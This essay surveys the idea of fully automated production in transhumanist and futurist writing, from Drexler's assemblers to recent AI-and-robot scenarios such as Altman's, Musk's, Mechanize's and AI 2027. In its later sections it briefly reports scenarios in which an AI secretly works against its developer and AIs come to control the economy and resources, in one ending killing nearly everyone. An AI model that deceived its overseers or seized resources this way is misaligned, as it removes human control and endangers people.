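# Complete Automation of Production in Futurist and Transhumanist Thought

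## What complete automation of production means

Complete automation of production is a state in which machines do every step of making every product, including making, powering and repairing the machines themselves. No country has come near it, but some futurists expect it. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, have written about it since the 1980s. Their early scenarios relied on molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building things by placing molecules exactly where a design requires. Since about 2014, most scenarios have relied on very capable AI and robots that build robots.

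### One bicycle

The word "every" covers a great deal, even for a simple product. In Cyclingnews' *How are bicycles made?*, Will Jones, a former mining geologist, traces the making of a steel bicycle from the ore onward. The ore probably comes from a mine in the Australian outback and crosses the desert by train. A smelter on the coast heats it until the iron separates from the waste, and adds carbon to make steel. Smelters tend to make only big things, such as girders, so a second firm turns the raw steel into seamless tube. A third firm, such as Reynolds in Birmingham, reshapes the tube for bicycles, and a frame builder cuts the pieces to fit and welds them. Aluminium instead goes through a chemical plant and then a tank of molten salts carrying about 400,000 amps, usually next to a power station.

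The frame is only one of a bicycle's 60 to 100 parts, which come from as many as 15 countries, according to Monocle's *Business: Cycling / Portugal*. The Portuguese assembly line it describes still involves many manual steps, and inspectors check for crooked rims and chipped paint.

For complete automation, machines would have to do all of the following without people:

- mine the ore and drill for the oil that goes into plastics and carbon fibre
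- generate the electricity and keep the grid working
- make the parts, from the frame down to the ball bearings
- assemble and inspect the bicycle
- move everything between mines, factories and the buyer's door
- repair the bicycle, and repair the equipment that made it
- design next year's model
- build the excavators, furnaces, trucks, robots and computer chips that do the rest

The last item makes the list circular. A welding robot contains motors, cables and chips, each of which requires its own mines and factories, and those factories are full of machines too. If people still have to build any of these machines, every bicycle still depends on some human labour.

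Many single steps in production are already automated. Jones notes that spiral chutes sort titanium-bearing sand automatically, separating out the heavier grains as the sand runs down. Semapa, in *Triangle's* (2024), describes a Portuguese company it owns as the first in the world to make aluminium frames for electric bikes robotically. But a factory with nobody on its floor can still depend on thousands of people at its suppliers.

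The definition covers only the making of things, so people might still teach, nurse or race bicycles in a world that met it. A customer who chooses the colour of a bicycle frame does not count as working, but someone employed to watch the production line does.

### Four claims

Writers on automation often slide between four different claims:

1. Machines can do every task in production.
2. Machines do every task more cheaply than people.
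3. Goods become nearly free.
4. Everyone gets them.

Even if robots could already do everything on the bicycle list, companies would still hire people wherever people cost less. In a student dissertation comparing bamboo and aluminium frames, Aaron Junjian Zhang put the life-cycle cost of making a basic aluminium frame in China at £19.74. A robotic line that made the same frame for £30 would prove that machines can do the job, but its owner would lose the order to the cheaper manufacturer.

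The comparison changes with local wages. Rein4ced, a Belgian maker of carbon-fibre frames, is an example. In January 2020 EIT (2020), an EU innovation body that supported the company, reported a plan to move production of some high-end frames from Asia to a new automated plant in Belgium. Pinkbike, in *European carbon manufacturer will replace rank and file workers with robots*, attributed the use of robots to the cost of European labour. In the process described by the trade magazine CompositesWorld, one line lays and consolidates carbon-fibre tapes, a second heats the resulting sheets and presses them into shells, and the shells are then fused into a frame. Machines could therefore do these steps, but it is harder to say whether they did them more cheaply than workers in Asia. Innovation Fund, in *Rein4ced*, records that the company went bankrupt on 29 December 2025 but gives no cause,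 so the bankruptcy doesn't show that the robots were too expensive.

If machines were cheaper than workers at every step, the price of the £19.74 frame might fall to, say, £12. It would not fall to zero, because wages are only part of what a frame costs. By Jones's figures, smelting the steel for one 1.5-kilogram frame takes about as much energy as a British household uses in a day. Aluminium in its typical mix of new and recycled metal takes 22 times as much energy as recycled steel. Futurists reasonably reply that machines would build the mines and power stations too, which would remove labour from those costs as well. But good ore deposits, land and places to put the waste would still cost money, because nobody can manufacture more of them on demand. Their prices could even rise if cheap machines increased demand for them.

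Suppose automation cut the cost of making a bicycle to £2. A company with the only patent, or the only machines, could still charge £500. Even at £2, some people might be unable to afford one, because the machines that made bicycles cheap may also have replaced the jobs they lived on. Who gets a bicycle would then depend on who owns the machines and on what governments do about taxes and benefits. Wide access also doesn't require automation or low production costs, since a city could buy every schoolchild a bicycle at today's prices from factories staffed by people.

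### Terms

*Post-scarcity* is a condition in which most goods are so cheap to make that nearly everyone can have them. The term combines claims 3 and 4, so writers who use it often assume without argument that low production costs lead to low prices for buyers. Post-scarcity writers usually accept that raw materials and energy are limited, and that some things will stay scarce whatever machines can do, such as positional goods, which people value because others do not have them.

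*Transhumanism* is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome basic human limits, such as ageing and limited intelligence. It concerns what people should be free to become, so someone can hold it without caring how goods are produced.

Three more terms, all from arguments about AI, are distinct from complete automation. A *superintelligence* is an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. An *intelligence explosion* is rapid growth in AI ability once AI does the work of improving AI, and is one proposed route to superintelligence. The *singularity* is a supposed period in which machines more intelligent than people would bring about very rapid change. A superintelligence might design a far better bicycle and still need people to mine the ore, at least until it had enough robots.

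### Older hopes

The wish for tools that work by themselves is far older than transhumanism. In *Politics*, written around 350 BCE, Aristotle imagined shuttles that wove and plectrums that played the lyre unguided, in which case "chief workmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves". He was explaining why households need slaves, not making a forecast. Karl Marx came closer to a forecast in 1858 in *The Fragment on Machines*, a passage from the notebooks that make up the *Grundrisse*. He described an automatic system of machinery beside which the worker becomes a "watchman and regulator". Each product needs less and less labour, and Marx thought the time saved could free everyone for art and science, but only once workers controlled their own surplus labour. Under capitalism, he argued, owners turn that time into more work. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the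 British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. Much sooner than that, farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the usual human effort. He warned of "technological unemployment" when ways of saving labour outrun new uses for it. Eventually, he expected people to share out the remaining work, perhaps in a fifteen-hour week, partly because most of them would be miserable with none. His predictions assumed no important wars and no important growth in population.

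Neither Marx nor Keynes described complete automation. In Marx's account, the worker remains as a watchman over production, and the *Fragment* calls direct labour "indispensable" even as its share shrinks. The future Keynes imagined still included a fifteen-hour working week.

The fifteen-hour week has not arrived either. Kaushik Basu calls Keynes's prediction "far off the mark" in *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* (Project Syndicate, 2024). In *Labor's Paradise Lost* (Project Syndicate, 2012), Robert Skidelsky blames distribution, because the well-off took most of the productivity gains after working hours stopped falling in the 1980s. Keynes's own essay suggests another explanation that, like Skidelsky's, does not depend on what machines can do. He distinguished needs that people feel regardless of what others have from needs that are satisfied only by being superior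 to others, and he allowed that the second kind might be insatiable. If so, people may keep working long after they have enough.

Socialists as well as transhumanists hope for full automation. The best-known recent example is *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*, a 2019 manifesto by the British writer Aaron Bastani. UnHerd quotes his definition of communism as a society in which "work is eliminated, scarcity replaced by abundance". The publisher's summary promises renewable energy, minerals from asteroids, and gene editing that will prolong life and virtually eliminate disease. A transhumanist could endorse most of that. According to the summary, technology will also push the value of food, healthcare and housing "towards zero" and bring luxury to everyone, which combines claims 3 and 4.

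Bastani (2020), in *Marx was a Fully Automated Luxury Communist*, presents Marx as the founder of this tradition, but the two fit only loosely. Bastani describes work under communism as "becoming more akin to play", while the *Fragment* states that "Labour cannot become play". He is more convincing when he argues that labour-saving machines do not by themselves produce free time. He quotes a 1987 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that growth in total output had historically more than made up for the labour saved on each unit. The report presented this as good for employment. Bastani sees it as the reason capitalism cannot deliver leisure, so he looks to a change of system. His argument is weakest on how that change would happen. Mark Featherstone, reviewing the book for *Theory, Culture & Society*, finds no theory of power or class struggle in it. Without one, Bastani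 explains how goods might become cheap but says little about why their owners would share them.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Most of the evidence about complete automation concerns the first claim, that machines can do every task. Much less concerns cost, and very little concerns who would get the goods.

Physical theory can show that a proposed machine would break no law of nature. The debate over assemblers, molecular-scale machines that would build products by guiding chemical reactions, is partly about whether they are physically possible. Showing that a machine is possible does not establish when it will be built. Bicycles were physically possible in Aristotle's day, but nobody built one for another two thousand years. In design studies, engineers work out the parts, mass and energy that a machine that does not yet exist would need. These studies are often most useful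 for exposing the part nobody knows how to make, and their figures are only as reliable as the assumptions used to calculate them.

Economists who model complete automation suppose that machines could do all work, then work out what would happen to wages, output and prices. Their models are not evidence about whether such machines will exist, but a good one can show that a popular conclusion does not follow from its premises, or that it follows only if some input, such as land, is unlimited.

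Laboratory tests and working factories show what has actually been done. A test can show that a device did something once, under conditions that researchers arranged. A factory is better evidence on cost because it has to sell what it makes, but only for the steps it performs. Innovation Fund described Rein4ced's production process as "fully automated", but the phrase covered making frames, not extracting the oil or building the robots.

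Forecasts and expert surveys record what informed people expect to happen and when. They deserve more weight if similar forecasts have proved accurate and if the forecasters stated their conditions as openly as Keynes did. Philosophical arguments concern whether people would have good lives once machines made everything. They can give reasons to want or dread complete automation, but those reasons are not evidence about whether it will happen.

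## How automated production entered transhumanist thought

Automated production entered transhumanism mainly through one book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. He proposed that assemblers could make goods cheaply and also build more assemblers. Related machines could enter the body and repair its cells, and cheap, strong products could make it possible to settle space. The book thus gave readers who cared about only one of these promises an argument for the other two.

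Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT, wrote in the foreword that the book prepared readers "to think of what we might become". Many transhumanists also read it as a book about the future of people rather than of products.

### Bodies and products as arrangements of atoms

Drexler's first chapter opens with a list of pairs: "Coal and diamonds, sand and computer chips, cancer and healthy tissue". Coal and diamond are both mostly carbon, and only the arrangement of the atoms makes one cheap and the other precious. Drexler explains the difference between diseased and healthy tissue in the same way. A technology that could put atoms wherever a design required could therefore be used both to manufacture diamonds and to heal diseased tissue.

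The premise is sound up to a point, but success in making bicycles would not guarantee success in repairing bodies, which is harder. A machine making a bicycle starts from raw material, follows a drawing and can scrap a bad frame. A machine repairing an old person would have to find the damage in trillions of cells, determine what each cell should look like, and keep the patient alive while it worked.

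A robot that welds frames has no obvious use against ageing, so anyone who expects ordinary robots to automate production needs another reason to expect longer lives. That reason is usually superintelligence, which could do medical research as well as run factories.

Drexler raised automated production and life extension together. In a passage that Frauenfelder excerpted alongside a short review, Drexler asks what will happen when assemblers and "automated engineering" end the need for most international trade, and then how society will change when people can extend their lives indefinitely. Assemblers would still need designs, which automated engineering would supply.

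Enthusiasts soon promised more than Drexler had. Frauenfelder wrote of "an infinite abundance of any conceivable material or object". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later technical survey, quotes Drexler's view that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist".

### From desktop factories to free atoms

The Extropians, a mostly libertarian circle that formed around the magazine *Extropy*, adopted the strong form of the idea. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the magazine in 1988, and More wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense. The group's reading list included *Engines of Creation* and Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*. In *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, written mostly in the 1990s, Hibbert, Eder and colleagues looked forward to desktop factories that could build "anything it is physically possible to build", including copies of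 themselves within hours. They also looked forward to robots small enough to repair proteins and DNA inside cells, which would end ageing and disease.

The Extropians argued that someone would pay once for the first self-replicating machine, and that output would then grow exponentially as the machine copied itself. They thought even a machine that could make only 99% of itself would have dramatic effects. They expected "unprecedented wealth" but opposed redistributing it by force, because they believed enforced equality of outcome "leads to stagnation and stasis". An Extropian could therefore expect goods to become nearly free without promising them to everyone.

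Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave far more thought to who would get them. He had reviewed Drexler's book in *Technology Review* in 1986, but his own scenario began with robots rather than molecules. In *The Age of Robots* (1993) he described four generations of general-purpose robots. The last, in the 2030s, would reason like people and design their own successors. Fully automated companies would then extract energy and raw materials, manufacture goods and do research. Robots would build objects layer by layer from computer descriptions, eventually at molecular resolution. People could have things made on the spot and broken down into raw materials after use.

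Moravec saw that this could go wrong even if every machine worked. Suppose robots take over farming and manufacturing, and people earn their living by selling services to one another. They spend their money on food and manufactured goods, but the robots don't buy haircuts or theatre tickets, so the money never comes back to them. In the extreme case, robots fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody can afford. Shareholders would still collect dividends and could hire everyone else, much as feudal lords kept tradesmen in business. Moravec doubted that voters would put up with that for long.

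Moravec proposed taxing the robot companies and paying the money out as pensions, "gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth". He also cited James Albus, head of automation at the US National Bureau of Standards, who had suggested in the early 1980s that every citizen should own stock in trusts that held automated industries. Moravec did not think goods would be entirely free, and he warned that communities that taxed too heavily would drive the companies away. His plan depends on voters controlling companies far more intelligent than they are. He proposed building obedience to the law into the companies' software, but this would be hard to do.

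In 1998 the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association with the British philosopher David Pearce. His essay *What is Transhumanism?* (Bostrom, 1998) lists molecular manufacturing among a dozen or so radical possibilities, including superintelligent machines, drugs that change personality and much longer lives. The essay returns to the idea of assemblers, claiming that an assembler given a design, energy and atoms would permit "dirt-cheap (but perfectly clean) production of almost any commodity".

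Under those three conditions, a person or machine still has to supply the design, and landowners and power companies can still charge for the atoms and energy. Bostrom did not discuss wages or ownership in this passage. He said that building the first assembler was "very hard", but thought it might happen in the first few decades of the 21st century.

Five years later, Bostrom made the claim more specific in *The Transhumanist FAQ* (2003). He wrote that mature nanotechnology would turn manufacturing into "a software problem", because once people had assemblers, the hard part of making something would be designing it, possibly with help from specialised AI. Automated systems could double the stock of capital in a few hours or less. Since assemblers would copy themselves, each additional unit of a product might cost about as much to make as firewood, hay or potatoes.

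Potatoes copy themselves, as assemblers would, but a sack still costs money because farmers need land, fertiliser and transport. Bostrom's comparison therefore suggests, perhaps unintentionally, that assembler-made goods would be very cheap but not free.

*Sustainable Superabundance* (Wood, 2019), subtitled "a universal transhumanist invitation", promises abundance in seven areas, from energy and food to creativity and democracy. In the chapter *Superabundance ahead*, on the website Transpolitica, the British futurist David Wood argues that bytes of information have become free and that "atoms of substance" can follow. Atomically precise manufacturing would cut the cost of clothing and shelter, and asteroids could supply raw materials if necessary.

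The analogy with bytes is weak because copying a film uses almost no new material, whereas every new bicycle needs kilograms of metal and the energy to shape them. Films are also not always free to watch, because someone owns the rights. Wood is more cautious about progress so far in a later chapter, *Towards abundant materials*. He concedes that work on many of Drexler's ideas has been "disappointingly slow" and asks transhumanists to press for more funding.

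### What abundance does for transhumanists

Transhumanists can use the prospect of abundance to explain how enhancement could be funded and how people could have time to develop themselves. They can also use it to answer the charge that only the rich would benefit from enhancement and to calm fears of overpopulation. The *Transhumanist FAQ* is a good place to test these arguments because Bostrom wrote it as a consensus statement, with help from close to a hundred people.

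Bostrom writes that nanotechnology could make "abundant resources for everybody" and also give people control over the chemistry of their bodies. He does not argue that the abundance would pay for the bodily control. He advises anyone who hopes to become posthuman, which means having basic capacities far beyond those of present humans, to save some money for future life-extension treatments. This advice is useful only if the treatments arrive while money still matters.

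One of his arguments for longer lives even depends on people continuing to work. He says the extra healthy years would be productive and "add economic value to society". In a completely automated economy, people would add little or no economic value through production in those years. A transhumanist who expects full automation has to defend long life on other grounds, and the FAQ offers many, such as more time with loved ones, more to learn and more fun.

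Bostrom answers the charge that only the rich would benefit from new technologies by pointing out that they usually get cheaper. He cites vaccines, penicillin and consumer electronics, but does not mention assemblers. He admits that the greatest advantages will go first to people who already have resources, and that a treatment to raise intelligence might at first make the wealthy wealthier. If a society finds the inequality unacceptable, he recommends progressive taxation and public services, including "genetic enhancements covered by social security". Technology can increase total wealth, he writes, but it does not settle how much a society should redistribute.

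This is more careful than the argument from abundance because it distinguishes low production costs from wide access. It is also less reassuring. Penicillin reached poor countries partly because governments and charities paid for it, and a falling price does not oblige anyone to do the same for life extension.

In discussing overpopulation, Bostrom says molecular manufacturing would make goods cleanly, help to clean up existing pollution and make it cheaper to colonise space. But he argues that these benefits could not support exponential population growth indefinitely. Even if people spread out at the speed of light, the region they could reach would grow only with the cube of time.

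Between the 1,000th and the 2,000th year of such an expansion, the volume within reach would grow eightfold, while a population growing at 1% a year would become about 21,000 times as large. Average income would eventually fall to subsistence level, however good the factories were. Bostrom concludes that only some limit on births, whether people choose it or a government imposes it, can keep average income growing in the long run.

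Some transhumanist technologies would make the problem worse. The FAQ discusses uploads, human minds transferred to computers, which could reproduce by copying themselves. Bostrom warns that resources could then "very quickly become scarce" without regulation. A fully automated world could therefore reach post-scarcity and then lose it because its inhabitants could reproduce faster than biological humans.

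Bostrom never argues outright in the FAQ that automation would free people to improve themselves. He comes closest when he jokes that nobody would find life meaningless without tax forms to fill in. His discussion of boredom is about making people more intelligent or resetting their usual level of happiness. Transhumanism, he writes, "is not about a fancier car, more money, or clever gadgetry". He discussed what people would do without work much later, in *Deep Utopia*.

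In *Towards abundant creativity*, Wood expects automation to free people from "back-breaking or soul-destroying" jobs to turn to music, art, sport and exploration. He adds that this will require a new social contract and large changes in attitude, because mass unemployment could also end in disaster. Moravec's expectations were more modest. He compared the future to Switzerland and the Gulf oil states, where he thought most citizens were content "to simply live their lives". If he was right, people would spend some of their free time on self-development and a great deal of it on ordinary leisure.

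The FAQ only partly supports the popular version of the case for abundance. Bostrom's strongest claim is that one technology could both make goods and repair bodies, but he relies on political solutions for fairness and population.

### Either idea without the other

Transhumanism does not depend on assemblers or any other technology so radical. Bostrom writes in the FAQ that there is no single "it" on which everything depends, since people might cure many diseases without curing all of them, or live healthier lives without becoming immortal. His list of enhancements already available includes exercise, education and coffee. The Technology Postulate in his 1998 essay holds that several of the changes listed there, or others equally profound, will become feasible within about seventy years. Gene therapy, mood drugs and longer lives could satisfy the postulate even if every factory still employed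 people.

Automation without transhumanism is at least as easy to find. Marx, in the *Fragment*, and Keynes, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, hoped for less labour without requiring any change to human biology. Drexler's later case also emphasizes goods. The publisher's summary of his *Radical Abundance* (2013) promises more of what people want at lower cost, and solar arrays as cheap as cardboard. ARIA, a British government research agency, has a similar aim. The summary of its *Manufacturing Abundance* places the assembly of molecules in a progression from stone and iron to plastic and silicon, and expresses the hope that it will "unlock sustainable abundance". Neither summary proposes changing human nature.

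Moravec went further and made the separation a legal requirement in his imagined future. In *The Age of Robots*, people who stay on Earth may improve their health, intelligence and lifespan "within broad human bounds". Anyone who wants to go beyond those bounds must give up the vote, police protection, the subsidised income and the right to live on Earth. In return, they receive a payment large enough to start a home in space. The people who live off automated industry are therefore those who remain recognisably human. Moravec thought radically transformed people would be too dangerous to have as neighbours.

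After Wood's book came out, Transpolitica announced a successor programme called RAFT 2035, in which the A stands for abundance. Transpolitica explained that the word "transhumanist" had moved into the background because it tended "to provoke many hostile reactions". The T still stands for transcendence, so the presentation changed more than the aims. The change suggests that the programme's promoters expected people to accept abundance more readily than a change in human nature.

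### Transhumanism and capitalism

In *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, Alexander Thomas (2024) argues that transhumanists revere what technology can do and neglect the society in which it develops, above all advanced capitalism. They tend to expect changes so radical that present social conditions look irrelevant. This objection applies to the idea that abundance will take care of fairness, because people who expect factories to cost nothing soon see no need to ask who owns them today.

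His deeper charge is that transhumanism and capitalism share a way of thinking, which he calls instrumentalism. Both treat nature, including human nature, as material to measure, control and put to use. He does not reject the values that transhumanists profess. Max More and Natasha Vita-More have written that transhumanism needs inclusivity, plurality and continuous questioning of knowledge, and Thomas argues that technology developed under present conditions would undermine all three. He gives each threat a name:

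- "data totalitarianism" makes continuous questioning less credible
- "transcendent conformity" threatens plurality
- "systemic dehumanization" works against inclusion

Transhumanists had addressed some of this criticism before Thomas wrote, so it would be unfair to accuse all of them of forgetting about society. Bostrom tells readers of the FAQ to join political struggles against present injustices. He also counts it as an existential risk that the first superintelligence might serve only its programmers or the corporation that commissioned it. Wood writes that there is "nothing inevitable" about superabundance and that it depends on politics, economics and public mood. Moravec proposed a tax plan. Thomas also distinguishes the libertarians from a "techno-progressive" wing, which wants the benefits to reach everyone.

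They can also reply that his evidence counts against capitalism more than against enhancement, since a public health service could offer the same treatment that a company sells to the rich. Thomas would not accept that the two can be separated so neatly, because he finds the urge to turn everything into an instrument in both transhumanism and the market. This claim is harder to assess, because doctors and engineers also treat bodies and materials as things to control, often with good results and under very different economic systems.

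His argument about the transition is stronger. Bostrom names the danger of a superintelligence that serves one corporation, and Wood calls for a new social contract, but neither explains in these texts why the owners of the first assemblers or robot factories would agree to share them. Moravec answered that voters would force them to. He also expected companies to leave places where taxes were too high, so the pensions he envisioned would depend on governments not undercutting one another's tax rates.

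## Today's scenarios, their dates and their assumptions

In the 1980s and 1990s, transhumanists expected automated production to start with a machine, the first assembler, which would make more assemblers and lead to cheap goods. Most writers today expect it to start with software, when a company builds a superintelligence, or at least an AI that can do any job a person can do at a computer. In their scenarios, the AI then invents and runs whatever machines production still lacks.

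The order of the inventions has therefore reversed. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* puts AI-directed human labor first, robot factories second, and nanotechnology third.

AI has improved quickly, while Wood himself called progress on Drexler's ideas disappointingly slow. A scenario that starts with AI also doesn't depend on any one device. If humanoid robots turned out badly, an AI could design something else, whereas a scenario that starts with assemblers fails if nobody can build one. But while an assembler would build whatever its design specified, a superintelligence might have goals of its own, so these writers now have to ask whether people would stay in charge of it.

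### Kurzweil, Altman and Musk

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, belongs to both periods. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He bases them on the long exponential fall in the price of computing, which he assumes will continue. He expects people to merge with AI through microscopic robots in the brain that would link human thought to computers. By 2045, most of a person's thinking would be nonbiological. He relies on nanotechnology both for these robots and for cheap manufacturing. The 2045 date refers to the merger, and he expects abundance to arrive before then.

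Sam Altman (2025), the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". He thought 2027 might bring robots that can do tasks in the real world, and he expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. With those two things and good governance, he argued, "we can theoretically have anything else". That is roughly true of manufactured goods such as bicycles, since cheap energy and clever engineering can make up for poor ore, but it is less true of land.

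In Altman's scenario, people make the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way". Those robots then run the whole supply chain, from mines and refineries to trucks and factories, and build more robots, which build chip factories and data centres. He gives no date, writing only that robots able to build other robots "aren't that far off". He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but not work itself. People would find new things to do for one another, partly because they care about other people and not much about machines. He hopes the jobs of the distant future will look "very fake" to us, as many of ours would to a medieval farmer.

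Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid robot, goes further. In a story first published in November 2025, Fortune (2026) reported his prediction that work will be optional and money irrelevant in 10 to 20 years, or between about 2035 and 2045. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Musk had told Peter Diamandis, the executive chairman of the XPrize Foundation, that "AI and robots are going to make so much stuff" that they will run out of things to do for people.

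That could happen only if people's wants have a limit, which Keynes doubted. Robots couldn't give everyone a house on the same stretch of coast, so people would still need some way, usually money, to decide who gets one.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* that Musk also concludes that retirement savings "won't matter". Bostrom's advice to would-be posthumans to save some money is safer. People who save and turn out not to need the money lose little, but those who don't save because they trust Musk's date could be poor in old age if it is twenty years too early.

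### Mechanize and the argument from inevitability

Altman and Musk both run companies that would profit from the future they predict. So do the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces in which AI systems can practise whole jobs. Its launch announcement, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*, gives the aim as "the full automation of the economy" and measures the market by what workers earn worldwide, about $60 trillion a year.

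Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that nobody can prevent complete automation. They begin with the history of invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. The Spanish and the Aztecs both had irrigation, street grids, currency and professional armies, although their societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. The paper concludes that people do not choose the order in which they discover technologies, and that somebody finds each one soon after it becomes possible.

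Next, the founders argue that societies cannot refuse a technology that gives a large advantage and has no good substitute. The United States could nearly give up on nuclear power because coal and gas also make electricity. Many countries built nuclear weapons because nothing else does the same job. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The founders accept that human cloning looks like an exception, but they argue that it would take decades or longer to give anyone an advantage, so one generation's restraint proves little.

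Finally, they argue that an AI that replaces workers will beat one that assists them. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, but a company with a thousand cleaning robots can clean a thousand rooms with no cleaners. Since a machine could in principle do any task, the same reasoning applies to virtually every job, and a country that refused to automate would fall far behind. They conclude that people can only hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about. The founders want to hasten it because they expect it to bring material abundance and cures that could greatly lengthen billions of lives.

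The history is the strongest part, but it doesn't show how people will use what they invent. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys, yet nobody there built carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them. Nuclear weapons are also an awkward example. Only nine countries have them, although many more could have built them, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Governments failed to stop the technology, but they have done much to limit who has it and what they do with it. With AI, such limits could matter more than whether somebody builds it. The cleaning example assumes the robot costs less than the cleaner, but the founders give no figures.

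They also give no date in the essay. Mowshowitz reports that two of them, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, had earlier told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they expected AI to be able to do everything a remote worker does by 2040 to 2045.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was responding to that podcast and the company's launch, not to the essay. He thinks the founders' dates are too late. They had reasoned that companies increased the computing power used for AI about ten-billion-fold in ten years and could soon manage only another thousandfold or so. Mowshowitz answers that algorithms are also improving and that AI already speeds up AI research. He also doubts that having many different tasks makes a job safe from automation. If AI could do nine-tenths of a travel agent's work, one agent could do what remained of ten agents' jobs.

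Mowshowitz thinks the case for Mechanize depends largely on how soon superintelligence arrives. If it is decades away, he considers automating ordinary jobs a reasonable way to get some benefit from AI, but if it is close, Mechanize's training methods could bring it closer and leave people less time to prepare.

Mowshowitz objects even more strongly to what the founders expect afterwards. They think AIs will gradually acquire most of the world's resources but won't bother to seize the rest, much as the United States doesn't bother to invade Sentinel Island, a tiny island in the Indian Ocean. He asks why AIs that already controlled the economy would stop there, and why they would maintain the public goods that people need to survive. Erdil expects people to live on their investments once wages fall. Mowshowitz replies that property rights have never been secure in the long run, and would be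 even less secure for owners far weaker than the AIs around them.

This counts against the founders' claim that sooner is better, though it doesn't refute the claim that full automation is coming. Even if it is coming, people have good reason to want it to arrive after they have prepared for it.

### Scenarios as stories

Calum Chace, a British writer on AI, sets his scenario in 2033, when most people earn their living by supervising AI agents. Several companies release new agents that have as much common sense as an adult and can do any human task without supervision. Firms that adopt them cut their costs so far that competitors must follow or go bankrupt. Within months, AI has replaced people in most jobs at most companies in the developed world. Some countries ban the agents, but almost all lift their bans within a year, as Mechanize's founders would expect. By 2034 the cost of a good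 standard of living is falling towards zero, though land, energy and raw materials still cost something.

Chace sets his story in 2033 but leaves the real date open, though he suggests that some time in the 2030s is plausible. The story follows the AI agents and leaves out the mines, robots and factories. That is a serious gap, because making accountants' work nearly free in 2033 would not by itself make a bicycle nearly free a year later.

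Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give much more physical detail in *AI 2027* (2025). In their scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain largely automates its own research during 2027, then finds signs that its best AI is secretly working against it. A committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using the system, and the scenario has a separate ending for each result.

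In both endings, a robot economy begins to grow rapidly in 2028. The United States and China create special economic zones, where officials waive the usual rules and AI directs construction. At first, people do much of the physical work. AI watches or talks to each factory worker through a phone or similar device and explains which part to install where.

*AI 2027* notes that the United States builds about a million cars a month, and estimates that converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. In the scenario, output reaches a million robots a month during 2028, counting driverless vehicles and assembly-line equipment as well as humanoids. Many of these robots make more machines. The scenario uses 2027 as roughly its authors' median guess for when AI will overtake people at all tasks, but they think progress that year could plausibly be up to five times slower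 or faster.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which describes itself as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this scenario, the United States and China agree to hold AI at about the level of top human experts for some years, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan barely delays automation. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), presenting an interview with Kokotajlo, report that only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37 under the plan, even though governments hold economic growth to one doubling a year. The group puts the chance of something like this plan happening at 5–20%.

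| Author | Route | Stated date | What must happen first | Who owns the machines | Are humans changed too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | AI and nanotechnology, then merger | Human-level AI 2029; singularity 2045 | Computing keeps getting cheaper exponentially | Not central to the forecast | Yes, by merging with AI |
| Altman | Superintelligence, and robots that run the supply chain | Useful robots perhaps 2027; abundance in the 2030s | People build the first million humanoids | Open; he wants wide access to superintelligence | Some, by choice |
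| Musk | AI and robots | About 2035–2045 | Robots become plentiful | Open; he expects money to stop mattering | Not needed for the forecast |
| Barnett and colleagues, Mechanize | AI agents that replace workers | None in the essay | AI learns whole jobs | Investors, including ordinary people with capital | Yes: longer lives, better cognition |
| Chace | Human-level AI agents | 2033, as a story | AI gains common sense | AI companies under strict state control, a few in state hands | No |
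| *AI 2027*, race ending | Superintelligence, then robot zones | People obsolete by late 2029 | AI automates AI research | Investors on paper, AIs in practice | Nearly everyone dies |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Superintelligence, then robot zones | Almost all work within a few years of 2029 | Researchers make AI trustworthy | Investors; a small committee controls the AIs | Possibly later |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | Expert-level AI first, superintelligence later | 8% in paid work by 2036–37; superintelligence 2040 | The US and China reach a deal | Many companies; citizens receive a dividend | Mainly better health |

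### What moves the dates

These forecasts differ by more than a decade, and much of the gap comes from different assumptions about how soon AI will have good robots. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in April 2028, and by May its robots match or exceed human dexterity at most kinds of movement. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* thinks humanoid robots are nowhere near good enough, and expects that even after a fully capable prototype exists, it will take 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots.

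If *AI 2027* is right about everything up to May 2028, including the prototype, and *Asterisk's* participant is right about the rest, then sometime between about 2038 and 2048 robots would become numerous enough to replace people. Changing that one assumption brings one of the fastest scenarios close to Musk's.

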